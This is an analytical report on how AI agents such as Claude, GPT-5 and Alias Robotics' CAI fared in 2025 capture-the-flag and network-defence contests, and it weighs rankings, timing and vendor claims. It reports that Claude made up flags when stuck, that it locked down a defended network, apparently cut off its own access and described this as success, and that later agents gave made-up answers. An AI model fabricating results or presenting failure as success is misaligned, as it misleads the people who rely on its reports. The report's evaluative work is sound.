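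When timing starts can affect the human time even more than which people are timed. Later in 2025, Palisade entered GPT-5 in three contests, and *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) measured human teams' times from the moment the organizers published a challenge. One challenge, Empties, asked players to recover a secret key from 19 signed messages and the program that had signed them. GPT-5 took 35 minutes. The fastest human team took 25 minutes, while the median successful team took 5 hours and 52 minutes, about fourteen times as long, and the mean was over 8 hours. Much of the median team's time may have gone on sleep, meals and other challenges.

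Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who made CAI, compared it with the fastest human solver of each of 18 Hack The Box practice challenges. They report that CAI was 346 times faster overall, but three challenges, all rated Very Easy, make up 95 percent of the total human time. One of them, SpookyPass, supposedly took the fastest person almost five days, against 19 seconds for CAI. A Very Easy challenge shouldn't take that long, so the clock was probably running while no one was trying. Without those three challenges, the ratio falls to about 20. The team concludes that Hack The Box's larger practice machines, which people race to solve, are a more realistic test. On 11 of those, CAI needed 27 hours in total and the fastest humans needed 16.

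The red dots are also uncertain. An agent could miss a Cyber Apocalypse challenge because it was too hard, because the harness had no connection, or because CAI had already stopped. If the last two kinds of failure stayed in the data, they lowered the horizon for reasons unrelated to the models' ability. The 78 minutes is best treated as a rough estimate for particular agents in March 2025, and is more likely too low than too high.

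### Whether open contests get more out of models

Drawing on the two events, Petrov and Volkov argue that organizations that test AI for dangerous abilities usually do their own elicitation and sometimes miss much of what a model can do. They propose adding open contests with prizes, which they call elicitation bounties, so that many outside groups try to get the best performance from a model at once.

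In-house testers had underestimated agents before. Turtayev and colleagues cite InterCode-CTF, where Google DeepMind had reported 24 solves out of 81 high-school-level challenges. Turtayev's team solved 81 out of 85. Their first agent had ten turns per challenge and a short memory of what it had done. Using GPT-4o, it solved 26 of the 85 on a single try. They then gave it a full history, more security tools and up to 30 turns, had it write a line of reasoning before each command, and used a stronger model, o1-preview, to make a plan partway through. They also allowed five tries. They credit the written reasoning with the largest improvement. The agent still solved 77 or 78 challenges when they removed the added software packages, the extra turns or the planning step, one at a time.

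Some of that gain has other explanations. DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0, an older model from a different company, and Turtayev and colleagues found signs of contamination. When they told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those challenges may have been very easy. Even so, one group got far more from models than another had. The elicitation was done in-house by a small team at Palisade, with no contest or prize, so the result supports only having a second group look at the problem.

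Newer models, and not only prizes, may explain why agents did so well in AI vs Humans. Petrov and Volkov had expected their own agent to solve about half the challenges, but outsiders entered agents that solved 19 of 20. Palisade's published agent ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), it was the most advanced model Anthropic offered when one of its researchers entered Claude in further contests after picoCTF. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran seven models in the same bare harness on 23 practice challenges. GPT-4o solved 11 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19, so switching models could by itself have produced a gain of that size.

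Anthropic also tested its own model in the contest, which allowed a nearly direct comparison with CAI. The two solved the same number of challenges. CAI was faster, but Anthropic calculated that this was due to its own late start. Five of the eight agents finished with 19 solves, so the contest was too easy to show whether one harness was better than another, or whether 500 hours of work had achieved anything that 17 hours could not.

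Cyber Apocalypse better supports Petrov and Volkov's argument. An outside group got much further than Palisade there, so anyone relying on Palisade's agents alone would have badly underestimated what AI could do in March 2025. Palisade's harness lacked a connection that CAI had. A competent team could have fixed this once it noticed, and outside groups help find such oversights because they are unlikely to have all the same ones.

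The bounties also cost Palisade less than the work cost the entrants. CAI's makers won $750 at AI vs Humans. Their own cost comparisons value an hour of human security work at $48.54, which puts 500 hours at about $24,000. But they were building a product they would keep using, and a good rank was useful publicity. Contest organizers can benefit from such work as long as companies have reasons like these to do it, but they can't count on it. Nor can they use the prizes to draw out a developer who prefers to keep a stronger agent secret.

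By the autumn, Palisade was getting higher ranks with almost no elicitation. Reworr and colleagues pasted challenges into ChatGPT with a prompt of a few sentences, or used OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They sometimes had to show ChatGPT an error message before it corrected its solution, so these were AI-assisted entries. At the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the most highly rated contests of 2025, GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 active teams and was in the top three for a third of the contest. It came 49th of 474 at CorCTF and 43rd of 518 at snakeCTF. All three placings were in the top 11 percent of active teams, compared with the top 13 percent for CAI in a contest that carried no weight in the world ranking. If a new model can place this high with a short prompt, a contest to find the best harness is less useful, at least on challenges of this difficulty.

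Testing whether open contests elicit more would require giving an in-house team and outside entrants the same model, the same amount of time and the same new challenges, which would have to be hard enough that nobody solves nearly all of them. The March contests controlled for none of these things. They are better evidence for another benefit that Petrov and Volkov mention, human data. Thousands of people, most of them unpaid, worked on the same new challenges as the agents under the same deadline. A laboratory would have to pay for a human baseline of that size.

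## Claude in seven contests of 2025

Between February and June 2025, Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven security contests designed mainly for people. Five were CTFs, and in the other two, university teams defended a computer network. Claude finished in the top quarter in three contests and solved no challenges in two. In the defence contests, it came 10th of 28 and 6th of 9.

Anthropic entered the contests quietly and published the results on 9 August, the day one of its researchers, Keane Lucas, spoke about them at DEF CON. Claude won none of the seven, although Axios, which had an early look at the results, wrote that it had been "racking up wins" in student contests. Axios reported that the project began on a whim when Lucas, in a hotel, noticed that picoCTF had started and wondered whether Claude could do some of the challenges. Anthropic's list starts a month earlier, with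 a defence qualifier that the company calls a preliminary experiment, so picoCTF was probably Claude's first CTF rather than its first contest.

### Why Anthropic entered public contests

Anthropic gives five reasons for testing Claude this way:

- Claude appears on the same scoreboard as a wide range of people, from high school students to professionals, so its score has a human baseline.
- The challenges are new, so Claude can't have seen the answers in training.
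- Most contests last for days, long enough for a model to fill its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can take in at once.
- A few days is too short to retrain the model, so the result is what Anthropic calls an "honest snapshot" of its abilities.
- In the defence contests, human attackers adapt to whatever Claude does.

Some of these reasons apply to only a few of the contests. For example, only the two defence contests had attackers. The deadline prevented retraining, but staff could still try new prompts or give Claude better tools partway through, as they did during the ten days of picoCTF. A rank from such a contest measures Claude together with the changes its staff made during the contest.

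Models also keep some advantage from training when the challenges are new. When Petrov and Volkov asked the fastest human teams in AI vs Humans how they had kept up with the agents, players said they already knew the standard techniques for such problems. A model trained on old write-ups has a similar advantage.

### The results

| Contest | Date in 2025 | Kind | Solved | Final rank | Share of the field |
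|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Regional CCDC, qualifier | 8 February | Defence, 8 hours | | 10th of 28 | top 36% |
| picoCTF | 7–17 March | Jeopardy | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 | top 2.8% |
| AI vs Humans | 14–16 March | Jeopardy | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 | top 19% |
| Western Regional CCDC, final | 28 March | Defence, 16 hours | | 6th of 9 | top 67% |
| PlaidCTF | 4 April | Jeopardy | 0 | | |
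| DEF CON CTF qualifier | 12–14 April | Jeopardy | 0 | | |
| Airbnb | 24–26 June | By invitation | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 | top 22% |

CCDC stands for Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude "often" placed in the top 25 percent, and Goldman (2025) repeated this in *Hacker, bodyguard, target*, published in Fortune. Claude placed that high in three of the seven contests.

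The picoCTF percentage is based on all registered teams, including 3,927 that solved nothing. Among the 6,533 active teams, Claude's 297th place was in the top 4.5 percent. That is still a high rank. The contest is aimed at high school students, but its challenges range from beginner to expert level. A year earlier, CTFAgent had placed only in the top 23.6 percent. The challenges and the field were different, so only part of that gap can be credited to Claude.

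### picoCTF and the chat window

Lucas began picoCTF by pasting the first challenge word for word into Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Claude needed an extra program, and Axios reports that it solved the challenge instantly once it had that program. At other times during the ten days, Claude had access to Kali Linux and could run security tools itself. Anthropic plotted Claude's score throughout the contest and marked which method staff were using at each point. The score rose most slowly while a researcher typed challenges into the chat window, and much faster with Kali.

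The invented Lost Receipt challenge shows why. In a chat window, Claude could guess that changing the number in the address would show another customer's receipt, and it could write the code to fetch all 50. A person would then have to run the code and paste back the output or error message, and do it again if the code had a mistake. With Kali, Claude runs the code, reads the error and corrects it itself.

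Anthropic's graph isn't a controlled comparison, though, and it probably makes the chat window look worse than it was. Claude makes progress in a chat only when someone is prompting it, and nobody could do that for the full ten days, so Claude may have been idle during some of the slow stretches. Lucas also used the chat window first, and if he started with the easiest challenges, Claude was earning few points per solve at that stage. Still, the effect is in the same direction as the results of Palisade's poorly equipped agents at Cyber Apocalypse later that month.

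The team that placed 297th was therefore AI-assisted for at least part of the contest. Staff seem to have given Claude little help. Axios reports that they usually stepped in only when it needed software installed. Most student teams in the CSAW competitions steered their models much more.

### Thirty-two minutes in AI vs Humans

In AI vs Humans, Claude solved 11 of 20 challenges in ten minutes and five more in the next ten, according to Axios. Axios doesn't name the contest, but it must be this one, since no other contest on Anthropic's list had 20 challenges and a missed start. Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at once, and Anthropic suggests that one copy per challenge might have been faster still.

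Claude started the 48-hour contest 32 minutes late and finished 30th. The delay mattered because every team from 20th to 33rd on the scoreboard that Petrov and Volkov published had 19 solves. Anthropic calculated that Claude would otherwise have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams. That doesn't match the scoreboard, which has two other AI teams above 22nd, CAI in 20th and Palisade's Claude Code agent in 21st.

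The finishing times make first place unlikely. CAI captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next agent, Palisade's, and Claude finished after Palisade's. Claude was therefore more than 30 minutes behind CAI, and starting 32 minutes earlier would have put it ahead only if the gap was less than 32 minutes. In that case, all ten teams from 21st to 30th place must have finished within two minutes of each other, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless the 30-minute figure is only approximate.

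Perhaps Anthropic took Claude's actual finish, 30th, from the official scoreboard and worked out the 22nd place from the raw data that Palisade supplied. Two extra human teams near the top of Anthropic's scoreboard would also explain the 22nd place, but they would have pushed Claude's actual finish down to 32nd, and Anthropic reports 30th.

There is little doubt that FCT finished 30th, as Petrov and Volkov report. Their record of invitations shows that they approached two frontier labs and that the one that accepted played as FCT, so FCT was very probably Anthropic.

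The late start lowered Claude's rank by at most ten places, because solving faster would not have moved it above the teams with 20 solves. Anthropic also corrected only its own start time. Other teams may have started late too, and correcting for everyone might have left Claude lower than 22nd. A more reliable result from the same data is that Claude, after adjusting for its late start, kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. This is presumably the basis for Axios' statement that Claude could have held first place at one point, though it would not have stayed there.

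### One fast hour at Airbnb

Airbnb's contest in June was for invited teams of up to five people from leading technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges within 60 minutes and was in 4th place. It solved two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

Claude's pace dropped abruptly from 13 solves in an hour to about one a day. It should have slowed gradually if Claude had been working steadily from easy challenges to hard ones. The most likely explanation is that Claude could solve nearly every challenge either within minutes or hardly at all. The human teams were slower on the easy challenges but kept going. A person who is stuck can spend an evening learning an unfamiliar technique and come back to the problem the next morning, while Claude seems to have gained much less from the extra time.

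CAI's three-hour run at Cyber Apocalypse left this question open. Claude's run at Airbnb is better evidence, but it is imperfect because Anthropic doesn't describe what its staff did after the first hour. They may have put less effort into prompting Claude once the quick solves stopped.

Anthropic takes the first hour as a sign that security experts could hand simple tasks to a model and spend their own time on difficult ones. It also expects attackers to benefit, arguing that models make it cheaper to exploit basic vulnerabilities and that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. The contests only partly support the claim about cheaper exploitation. Claude found simple flaws quickly, but each challenge had a planted flaw and a flag that confirmed the solution, whereas an attacker looking at a real company's website doesn't know whether there is anything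 to find.

### Nothing solved at PlaidCTF and DEF CON

PlaidCTF is an expert contest organized by PPP, the Carnegie Mellon team. Claude attempted its challenges many times and solved none. A week later, it also solved nothing in the DEF CON qualifying round. Anthropic had expected this after PlaidCTF, so the second result adds little new information.

In Claude's defence, Anthropic points out that about 70 percent of the teams that entered PlaidCTF also solved nothing. This is a weaker defence if many of those teams never played. Even in AI vs Humans, a much easier contest, 61 percent of registered teams solved nothing, most of them presumably because they never tried. At picoCTF the figure was 38 percent.

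Suppose that, of every 100 teams entered in PlaidCTF, 60 never opened a challenge, 10 tried but solved nothing, and 30 solved something. Claude also solved nothing, so it would be level with the bottom quarter of the 40 teams that took part. If all 100 had made a serious attempt and still only 30 had solved something, Claude would be level with the bottom 70 percent. Both are poor results, but the second would mean that Claude did no worse than a typical PlaidCTF team.

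A score of zero also doesn't show whether Claude was one step from a flag on several challenges or lost from the start on all of them. PlaidCTF was too hard to measure an agent at this level. Both zeros date from April 2025 and don't indicate how later agents have done in elite contests.

Claude sometimes made up flags when it was stuck at PlaidCTF, according to *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*, Lucas's (2025) summary of his DEF CON talk. Flags often contain a phrase that fits the challenge, so a model can write one that looks right without solving the challenge. Imperturbable, an entrant in AI vs Humans, also met this problem, and told Petrov and Volkov that some of the work on prompts was meant to stop the model from guessing flags based on their likely meaning.

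People guess flags too, and a wrong guess in a contest usually does little harm because the website rejects it at once. A wrong guess would matter more in ordinary security work, where nobody has a stored answer to check the model's report against.

### Defending a network against people

The CCDC is for university students and resembles an attack/defence CTF in which the teams only defend. Each "blue team" takes charge of a network full of weaknesses and tries to keep its services running while the organizers' "red team" of human attackers breaks in. Claude played in the Western Regional qualifier in February and the regional final in March.

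Claude placed 10th in the qualifier, but two things distorted that result in opposite directions, and nobody can say which had the larger effect. The red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the students, which helped Claude. Anthropic's researchers had also accidentally given Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands, which held it back.

For the regional final, the researchers gave Claude a better tool that showed it something closer to what a person would see on the screen. They also divided the work among specialized kinds of Claude persona, including one that closed off weaknesses in the network and another that dealt with break-ins. Anthropic reports that Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services. Claude had an advantage here too, because the students had to defend physical equipment such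 as security cameras and Claude did not. Anthropic had no practical way to reproduce the students' exact setup.

Five student teams still finished above Claude, which placed 6th of nine in the March final. It had placed 10th of 28 in the February qualifier, but its opponents in the final had all qualified for it. If those eight student teams were the top eight from the qualifier, all of them had beaten Claude in February, and three finished below it in March. Better tools probably account for some of that improvement, and the missing cameras may too.

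### An aquarium and a philosophy of lockdown

In the Western Regional, one of the defence contests, Claude also failed in a way that is hard to imagine in a person. One server played an animation of an aquarium, with fish drawn in text characters, whenever anyone logged in. Lucas told Axios that a person would press Control-C to stop it, but Claude never managed to log in to that server.

According to Anthropic, the animation filled Claude's context window with pictures of fish almost immediately. When the window was nearly full, the harness had Claude write a summary of its progress, and a fresh copy of Claude carried on from there. The summary described the fish but left out the reason for logging in, so the next copy didn't know it had been trying to reach a server. The harness was part of the problem. On a person's screen, each frame of an animation replaces the one before, but a harness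 that passes on everything the terminal prints adds every frame to the text the model has to read. Limiting the output of each command would probably have been enough to get Claude past the animation.

The other failure came during qualifying and also involved repeated summaries. Anthropic says the summaries generally worked well, but after many rounds Claude stopped defending the network and wrote a long document headed "Philosophical security status". The document discussed four machines in the vocabulary of Heidegger, Sartre and Kant, and concluded that "Non-access defines perfect defense". It ended with a small program whose only function was to repeat a line about the love of lockdown every second.

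Claude's philosophical text also contains a fairly plain status report. The router was dropping traffic, the main Windows server was locked, the website was down and the payment system's ports were closed. It includes a suggestion to wait for someone with physical access to restore things. Claude may have locked down the network so tightly that it cut off its own access, and then described this as success. That is a losing position in a CCDC, where teams have to keep their services available.

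Anthropic doesn't fully understand the behaviour, but compares it to two others. One is what Anthropic calls an "identity crisis", which Claude had during Project Vend, an experiment in which it ran a small business for about a month. The other is the tendency of long conversations between two copies of Claude to turn spiritual. In all three cases the model was working from a long text that it had mostly written itself. If one summary has a slightly odd tone, the next copy of Claude may treat that tone as normal and go further, with nobody to interrupt. This explanation would fit what happened in the qualifier, but Anthropic hasn't tested it.

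Short jeopardy challenges probably would not have exposed either problem. Claude solved most of what it could in the first hour or so of jeopardy contests, long before its summaries had time to drift. The defence contests gave it eight and sixteen hours of work in which every decision depended on earlier ones, so they better support Anthropic's interest in long events.

### Which models played, and what has happened since

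Anthropic doesn't name the models in its account of the seven contests. Axios' account suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet competed in March and April. Anthropic released that model after the February qualifier, and had released its Claude 4 models by the Airbnb contest in June. The seven results therefore probably come from more than one model, and a newer model may partly explain the 15 solves at Airbnb.

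These models were soon out of date. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) reports scores on 37 challenges from Cybench, a benchmark of past CTF problems. With ten attempts at each challenge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.9 percent and its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent. Either model may have seen some of the problems in training, which would have raised its score. The post reports no new live contests.

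In March 2026, a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents returned to the Western Regional final and came fifth of nine, again without the physical devices. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026), a red-team member's account, adds that the judges found more than half of the agents' answers to the contest's business tasks nonsensical, made up or incomplete. Claude had gained only one place in a year, but the student teams now had help from Claude too, because Anthropic had given each of them $100 of credit. At the national final in April, an Anthropic team of up to 32 agents came seventh of 11, according to *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The Star, 2026).

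## Alias Robotics' agent at Dragos and Pointer Overflow

In autumn 2025, Alias Robotics entered its agent CAI in two more competitions against people. CAI had been the best-placed agent in both Hack The Box contests that March. It came sixth of more than 1,200 teams in the Dragos OT CTF and 21st of 635 in Pointer Overflow. The company has cited these results, along with a win over other AI teams at NeuroGrid, to argue that agents have made jeopardy contests obsolete. CAI placed far higher at Dragos than any agent had in the spring, but it had human help, and three human teams solved a challenge that it could not.

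### CAI's design and its maker's interest

CAI is an open-source harness with several ready-made agents. One attacks systems, one defends them, and one looks for flaws in websites. The agents can run commands, write code, search the web and hand tasks to one another. A person can interrupt at any point.

The harness is free for research, but its main model, alias1, is a commercial product. Alias Robotics' sales page, *CAI PRO*, offers unlimited use of alias1 and a commercial licence for €350 a month. The company therefore gains customers from a good contest result, and its papers sometimes read like advertisements. *Cybersecurity AI*, its December 2025 paper on the year's five contests, tells organizations that "the economic excuse for inaction no longer exists". In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) repeat the contest results and declare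 no competing interests, although all but two of them work for the company.

In the design that *Cybersecurity AI* describes, alias1 does most of the work, and a stronger, more expensive model takes over for a few steps when alias1 seems unsure. The harness estimates uncertainty from two signals. One is perplexity, which measures how hesitantly the model chose each piece of text it wrote. It equals 1 if the model was certain every time and 2 if it was in effect tossing a coin between two options. The other is the model's own stated confidence, c, that it will solve the task. The harness puts both on a scale where higher means less certain and combines them:

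H₁ = log(perplexity) ÷ log(vocabulary size)

H₂ = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c)

U = 1 ÷ (0.7 ÷ H₁ + 0.3 ÷ H₂)

In practice the stated confidence hardly affects U. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text and a perplexity of 1.21 (the average in a session that the paper plots), U is about 0.023 whether the stated confidence is 90 percent or 50 percent. At 90 percent confidence, raising the perplexity to 2 more than triples U, to 0.080. The paper is also inconsistent about when the stronger model takes over. In one passage this happens when U rises above a threshold, but in a figure caption it happens when U falls below one. Only the first makes sense if the aim is to get help when alias1 is unsure.

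The company promotes this arrangement mainly on cost. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the second model, taking over for two steps at a time, the paper puts a billion tokens at $119, against $5,940 for Opus alone. That is 2 percent, which implies one switch in every hundred steps, and hard challenges would presumably cause more. The calculation also treats alias1 as free. A billion tokens is about a month's use for one agent, so adding a month's subscription brings the total to about $500, which would still be a large saving.

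Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so it can't have been the second model at Dragos in October. The team says it used other companies' models there "occasionally" but doesn't name them. It would be useful to know how often, because alias1 is not especially strong. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that in the company's own later test on 33 Cybench challenges, alias1 solved 14, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.5 solved 27.

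### How much people helped

CAI's lead author, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, has warned against calling such systems autonomous. In a June 2025 essay, also titled *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches sorts security tools into levels from 0 to 5. Level 5, where AI handles everything without people, doesn't exist yet. CAI aims for Level 4, which covers planning, scanning, attacking and repairing with little human involvement. But by the essay's definitions, any system with "required human clicks" is Level 3 at most.

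Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* that CAI needed people at Dragos to fetch the challenges, submit the flags and "provide minimal hints". They describe the run as "not fully autonomous", but Alias Robotics says on a promotional page, *Dragos OT CTF 2025*, that CAI competed in "fully automated mode".

If people had only fetched files and submitted flags, the entry would still be autonomous, because neither step helps solve a challenge. The hints are harder to classify because they may have been the organizers' own, which the team fed to CAI whenever it attempted a challenge, or advice from staff. The team also mentions "minor intervention to guide the exercises", and people worked on the hardest challenge CAI attempted. Sixth place therefore went to an AI-assisted team, though the AI probably did nearly all the solving.

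The human steps also slowed CAI down, for example in a 400-point challenge called Mortimer's Admin Utility 1. Players received a program named danger.exe, a warning not to run it, and a hint that the task was simpler than string theory. CAI took the hint literally and used strings, a standard tool that lists the readable text inside a file. It found the flag in 26 seconds. CAI then ran several unnecessary checks, and a person submitted the flag about six minutes after CAI had found it.

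Much less is known about Pointer Overflow. The agent's 24 hours of work came in blocks spread over 60 hours, so someone evidently started and stopped it. *Cybersecurity AI* doesn't describe what else people did, so it is unclear whether the entry was autonomous or assisted.

### Sixth place at Dragos

Dragos is a security company specializing in operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and factories. Its 48-hour jeopardy contest began on 29 October 2025. The story followed an invented hacking group, the Ember Jackals, from a phishing email to a break-in at an industrial plant, and players worked through event logs, recorded network traffic and suspicious programs. According to Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year*, nearly 2,000 players formed more than 1,200 teams, so most teams must have had one or two members.

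The table gives the scores that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues took from the leaderboard, before deductions for hints.

| Final rank | Team | 1 hour | 7 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gr1dGuardi4ns | 2,100 | 8,700 | 18,900 | 19,900 | 33 |
| 2 | hxteam | 1,300 | 8,100 | 11,500 | 19,900 | 33 |
| 3 | OTóż.to | 2,900 | 8,700 | 14,700 | 19,900 | 33 |
| 4 | Adamastor | 2,900 | 10,900 | 16,300 | 18,900 | 32 |
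| 5 | TugaPwners | 2,100 | 10,900 | 12,900 | 18,900 | 32 |
| 6 | CAI | 2,100 | 11,700 | 18,900 | 18,900 | 32 |

CAI's makers say it was in first place between hours 7 and 8. It appears from their own data to have led for somewhat longer, since it passed 15,000 points after 8.57 hours and no other top-ten team did so until 9.28. The team then paused CAI, which still had 15,100 points at hour 13. It reached 18,900 after 20.3 hours and solved nothing more before the team switched it off at hour 24.

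The company attributes the final rank to this last pause, but by then CAI had only two challenges left. No team solved one of these, Kiddy Tags – 1. (Dragos counts 33 challenges and the company counts 34, probably because Dragos leaves this one out.) The other, Moot Force, was worth 1,000 points. CAI had already tried it, with human help, by guessing answers in bulk and by timing the program's responses.

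The pause therefore made CAI miss at most one challenge. Only the top three teams solved Moot Force, which accounts for their entire 1,000-point lead over CAI. CAI might have solved it with another day. Gr1dGuardi4ns was tied with CAI at hour 24 and earned its last 1,000 points on the second day. But CAI had made no progress for almost four hours when it was paused, and its makers give two explanations for stopping. In one place, they say they had planned from the start to limit play to 24 hours. In another, they say they saw diminishing returns and judged that the remaining challenges needed knowledge or creativity that agents lacked. If the second explanation is right, a longer run probably wouldn't have changed the result.

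The makers also blame the points CAI lost by taking every available hint. Dragos gave free hints on the easier challenges and deducted one point for each hint on the hard ones, so the penalties were tiny compared with Moot Force. They may still have dropped CAI two places. Adamastor and TugaPwners both finished on 18,900 points, which was CAI's total before deductions. CAI reached that total first, since neither rival had it by hour 24. Under the usual tie-break, which favors the team that reached the score first, CAI would have come fourth if it had solved the same challenges without paid hints.

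### The 37 percent speed advantage

Alias Robotics' most repeated figure from Dragos is that CAI was 37 percent faster than elite human teams. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured speed by dividing 10,000 points by the time each team took to reach that score. CAI took 5.42 hours, or 1,846 points an hour. The five human teams that finished above it averaged 1,347 points an hour.

One team, hxteam, pulls that average down. The five human teams' speeds were 1,789, 1,714, 1,402, 1,338 and 491 points an hour, and hxteam was the slowest even though it came second in the contest. After seven hours it had 8,100 points, only 600 fewer than the eventual winner, but it didn't pass 10,000 until hour 20, presumably because its members were asleep. Without hxteam, the human average is 1,561 and CAI's lead shrinks to 18 percent. Against the fastest human team, Adamastor, the lead is 3 percent, or about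 ten minutes.

Leaving out a team because it lowers the average is a little arbitrary too. Using the median of the five teams, 1,402 points an hour, reduces hxteam's influence without dropping it, and gives CAI a lead of 32 percent. The same table also lists CAI as needing 15.7 percent less time than a human average of 6.43 hours. But the five teams' times average 9.28 hours, and the average is close to 6.43 only if the slowest team is left out.

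The choice of 10,000 points affects the result more than the choice of average does. The same data include the times at which each team reached 5,000 and 15,000 points, and the company's method gives very different results at those scores.

| Points reached | CAI's time | Fastest human team's time | CAI's speed against the five-team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.45 h | 1.65 h | 38% slower |
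| 10,000 | 5.42 h | 5.59 h | 37% faster |
| 15,000 | 8.57 h | 9.28 h | 119% faster |

CAI started slowly, which its makers attribute to the many short early challenges that needed a person's attention. It then overtook the human teams, and its lead over their average grew while most of them were scoring little. Software that doesn't need sleep has an advantage in endurance over people who do, but the company presents the figure as a measure of early speed.

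The 37 percent figure comes from one milestone in one of the year's contests, but by 2026 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues were applying it to all of them, describing CAI as "consistently solving challenges 37% faster than elite human teams". They also suggest, based on CAI's speed, that such agents could cut the time security teams take to detect and respond to routine incidents by at least 30 to 40 percent.

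### A late entry at Pointer Overflow

Pointer Overflow is a slower and easier contest. It honours the students of a cybersecurity programme at the University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point, and in 2025 it ran from 14 September to 16 November. CTFtime describes it as a contest for beginners, with 80 challenges that the organizers released ten at a time over eight weeks, and gives it no weight in the world ranking. The first prize was $200.

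CAI joined Pointer Overflow on 4 November, the 51st day of the 64-day competition. It solved 44 challenges in its first eight and a half hours and had solved 58 when it stopped, earning 11,500 of a possible 16,000 points. It peaked at 14th place and finished 21st of 635 teams.

*Cybersecurity AI* projects that CAI would have reached the maximum score in about 80 hours, compared with the 31 to 54 days that the top three teams spent. That roughly matches CAI's average of 192 points an hour over its 60 hours, a pace at which the remaining 4,500 points would have taken about 23 more hours. But CAI slowed down, scoring 8,700 points in the first 30 hours and only 2,800 in the next 30. At the later pace, it would have needed another 48 hours, for a total of 108.

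Even the 108-hour estimate holds only if the last 22 challenges were no harder than the ones CAI was solving towards the end. They probably were, since solvers generally leave the hardest challenges until last. At Dragos, CAI went from 15,000 points to its final score within half a day and then couldn't solve the one remaining challenge that people could. A longer run at Pointer Overflow would most likely have raised CAI's score but still left it short of the maximum.

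The comparison with human teams has a simpler flaw. The organizers released ten challenges a week, so no team that started on the first day could have finished in 80 hours. If the organizers kept to their schedule, the last ten challenges appeared on 2 November, two days before CAI joined with all 80 available. By the paper's calculation, CAI was also 17 times faster than the leaders during their final day, but by then the leaders had between 93 and 96 percent of the points and little left to solve.

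It is also debatable whether challenges that had been public for up to seven weeks still counted as new. They were almost certainly too recent for the models to have learned them in training. But CAI's tools include web search, and by November other players could have posted hints or solutions to the early challenges. There is no evidence that they did, or that CAI looked, and organizers usually forbid players to publish solutions while a contest is running. A late entrant also benefits legitimately, because the organizers have had weeks to fix faulty challenges and clarify confusing ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence than a replay of an old contest, but weaker than an entry that starts at the same time as everyone else.

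### Whether jeopardy contests are a solved game

*Cybersecurity AI* concludes from these two contests, the two in March, and NeuroGrid that jeopardy contests have become "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents". CAI solved 94 percent of the challenges at Dragos and 91 percent at NeuroGrid. The paper argues that when several entrants solve almost everything, only speed separates them on the scoreboard, and a machine that works in parallel without rest will be fastest. A contest that ranks entrants this way no longer identifies the best security experts.

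The paper then argues that such contests were never a good measure of expertise. It compares a professional who spends 10,000 hours on CTF challenges with one who spends 100, then moves on to finding new kinds of flaws and designing defences. The first wins the contests, but the second has more of the skills that real security work demands. The paper likens agents to a more extreme version of the first professional. It recommends keeping jeopardy challenges to check that new versions of an AI system haven't become worse, and using attack/defence contests, in which opponents react, to evaluate both people and AI. The company has studied attack/defence contests separately.

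The second argument has some force, since real security work offers no guaranteed solution and no flag to confirm one. But if CTF scores are weak evidence of how well people do real security work, they are also weak evidence of how well CAI does it. The paper is therefore inconsistent when it uses the Dragos result to claim that industrial companies can no longer rely on defenders who work at human speed.

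CAI's record also fits the first argument poorly. The two solve rates of more than 90 percent exclude Pointer Overflow, a contest for beginners where CAI missed 27 percent of the challenges. They also exclude Cyber Apocalypse, though CAI played for only three hours there. The paper's claim that CAI was 20 times faster than human teams comes from NeuroGrid, where all the other entrants were AI teams.

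The paper's section on limitations partly concedes the point under the heading "the last 5% problem". CAI regularly failed on challenges that required cultural or contextual knowledge, that their designers had deliberately obscured, or that had several stages with hidden connections between them. The paper acknowledges that these challenges "may preserve some evaluative value". They mattered more than that at Dragos, where Moot Force, worth 5 percent of the points, separated the top three teams from everyone else, including CAI.

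CAI's first tests had shown a similar weakness on hard problems. In early 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared it with the fastest person on each of 54 practice challenges. CAI was 11 times faster in total, but took longer than people on the challenges rated Hard and about 50% longer on those rated Insane. It was also slower in crypto and pwn.

The case for obsolescence was therefore premature when Alias Robotics made it in December 2025. It has grown stronger since, because newer models solve nearly all the challenges at some contests, such as BSidesSF in 2026. But the hardest challenges can still favour people. In a large Hack The Box contest in 2026, the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team (Help Net Security, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*).

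Jeopardy contests also have purposes other than ranking experts. Pointer Overflow returned in September 2026 with the same format, and CTFtime again describes it as a contest for learners and newcomers. A student who works out how to recover a hidden message learns the same thing even if an agent could have done it in a minute. But an agent can spoil the student's chance of a prize or a fair ranking. The organizers now award separate prizes to academic teams, other teams and individuals.

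## NeuroGrid and Project Nightfall on Hack The Box

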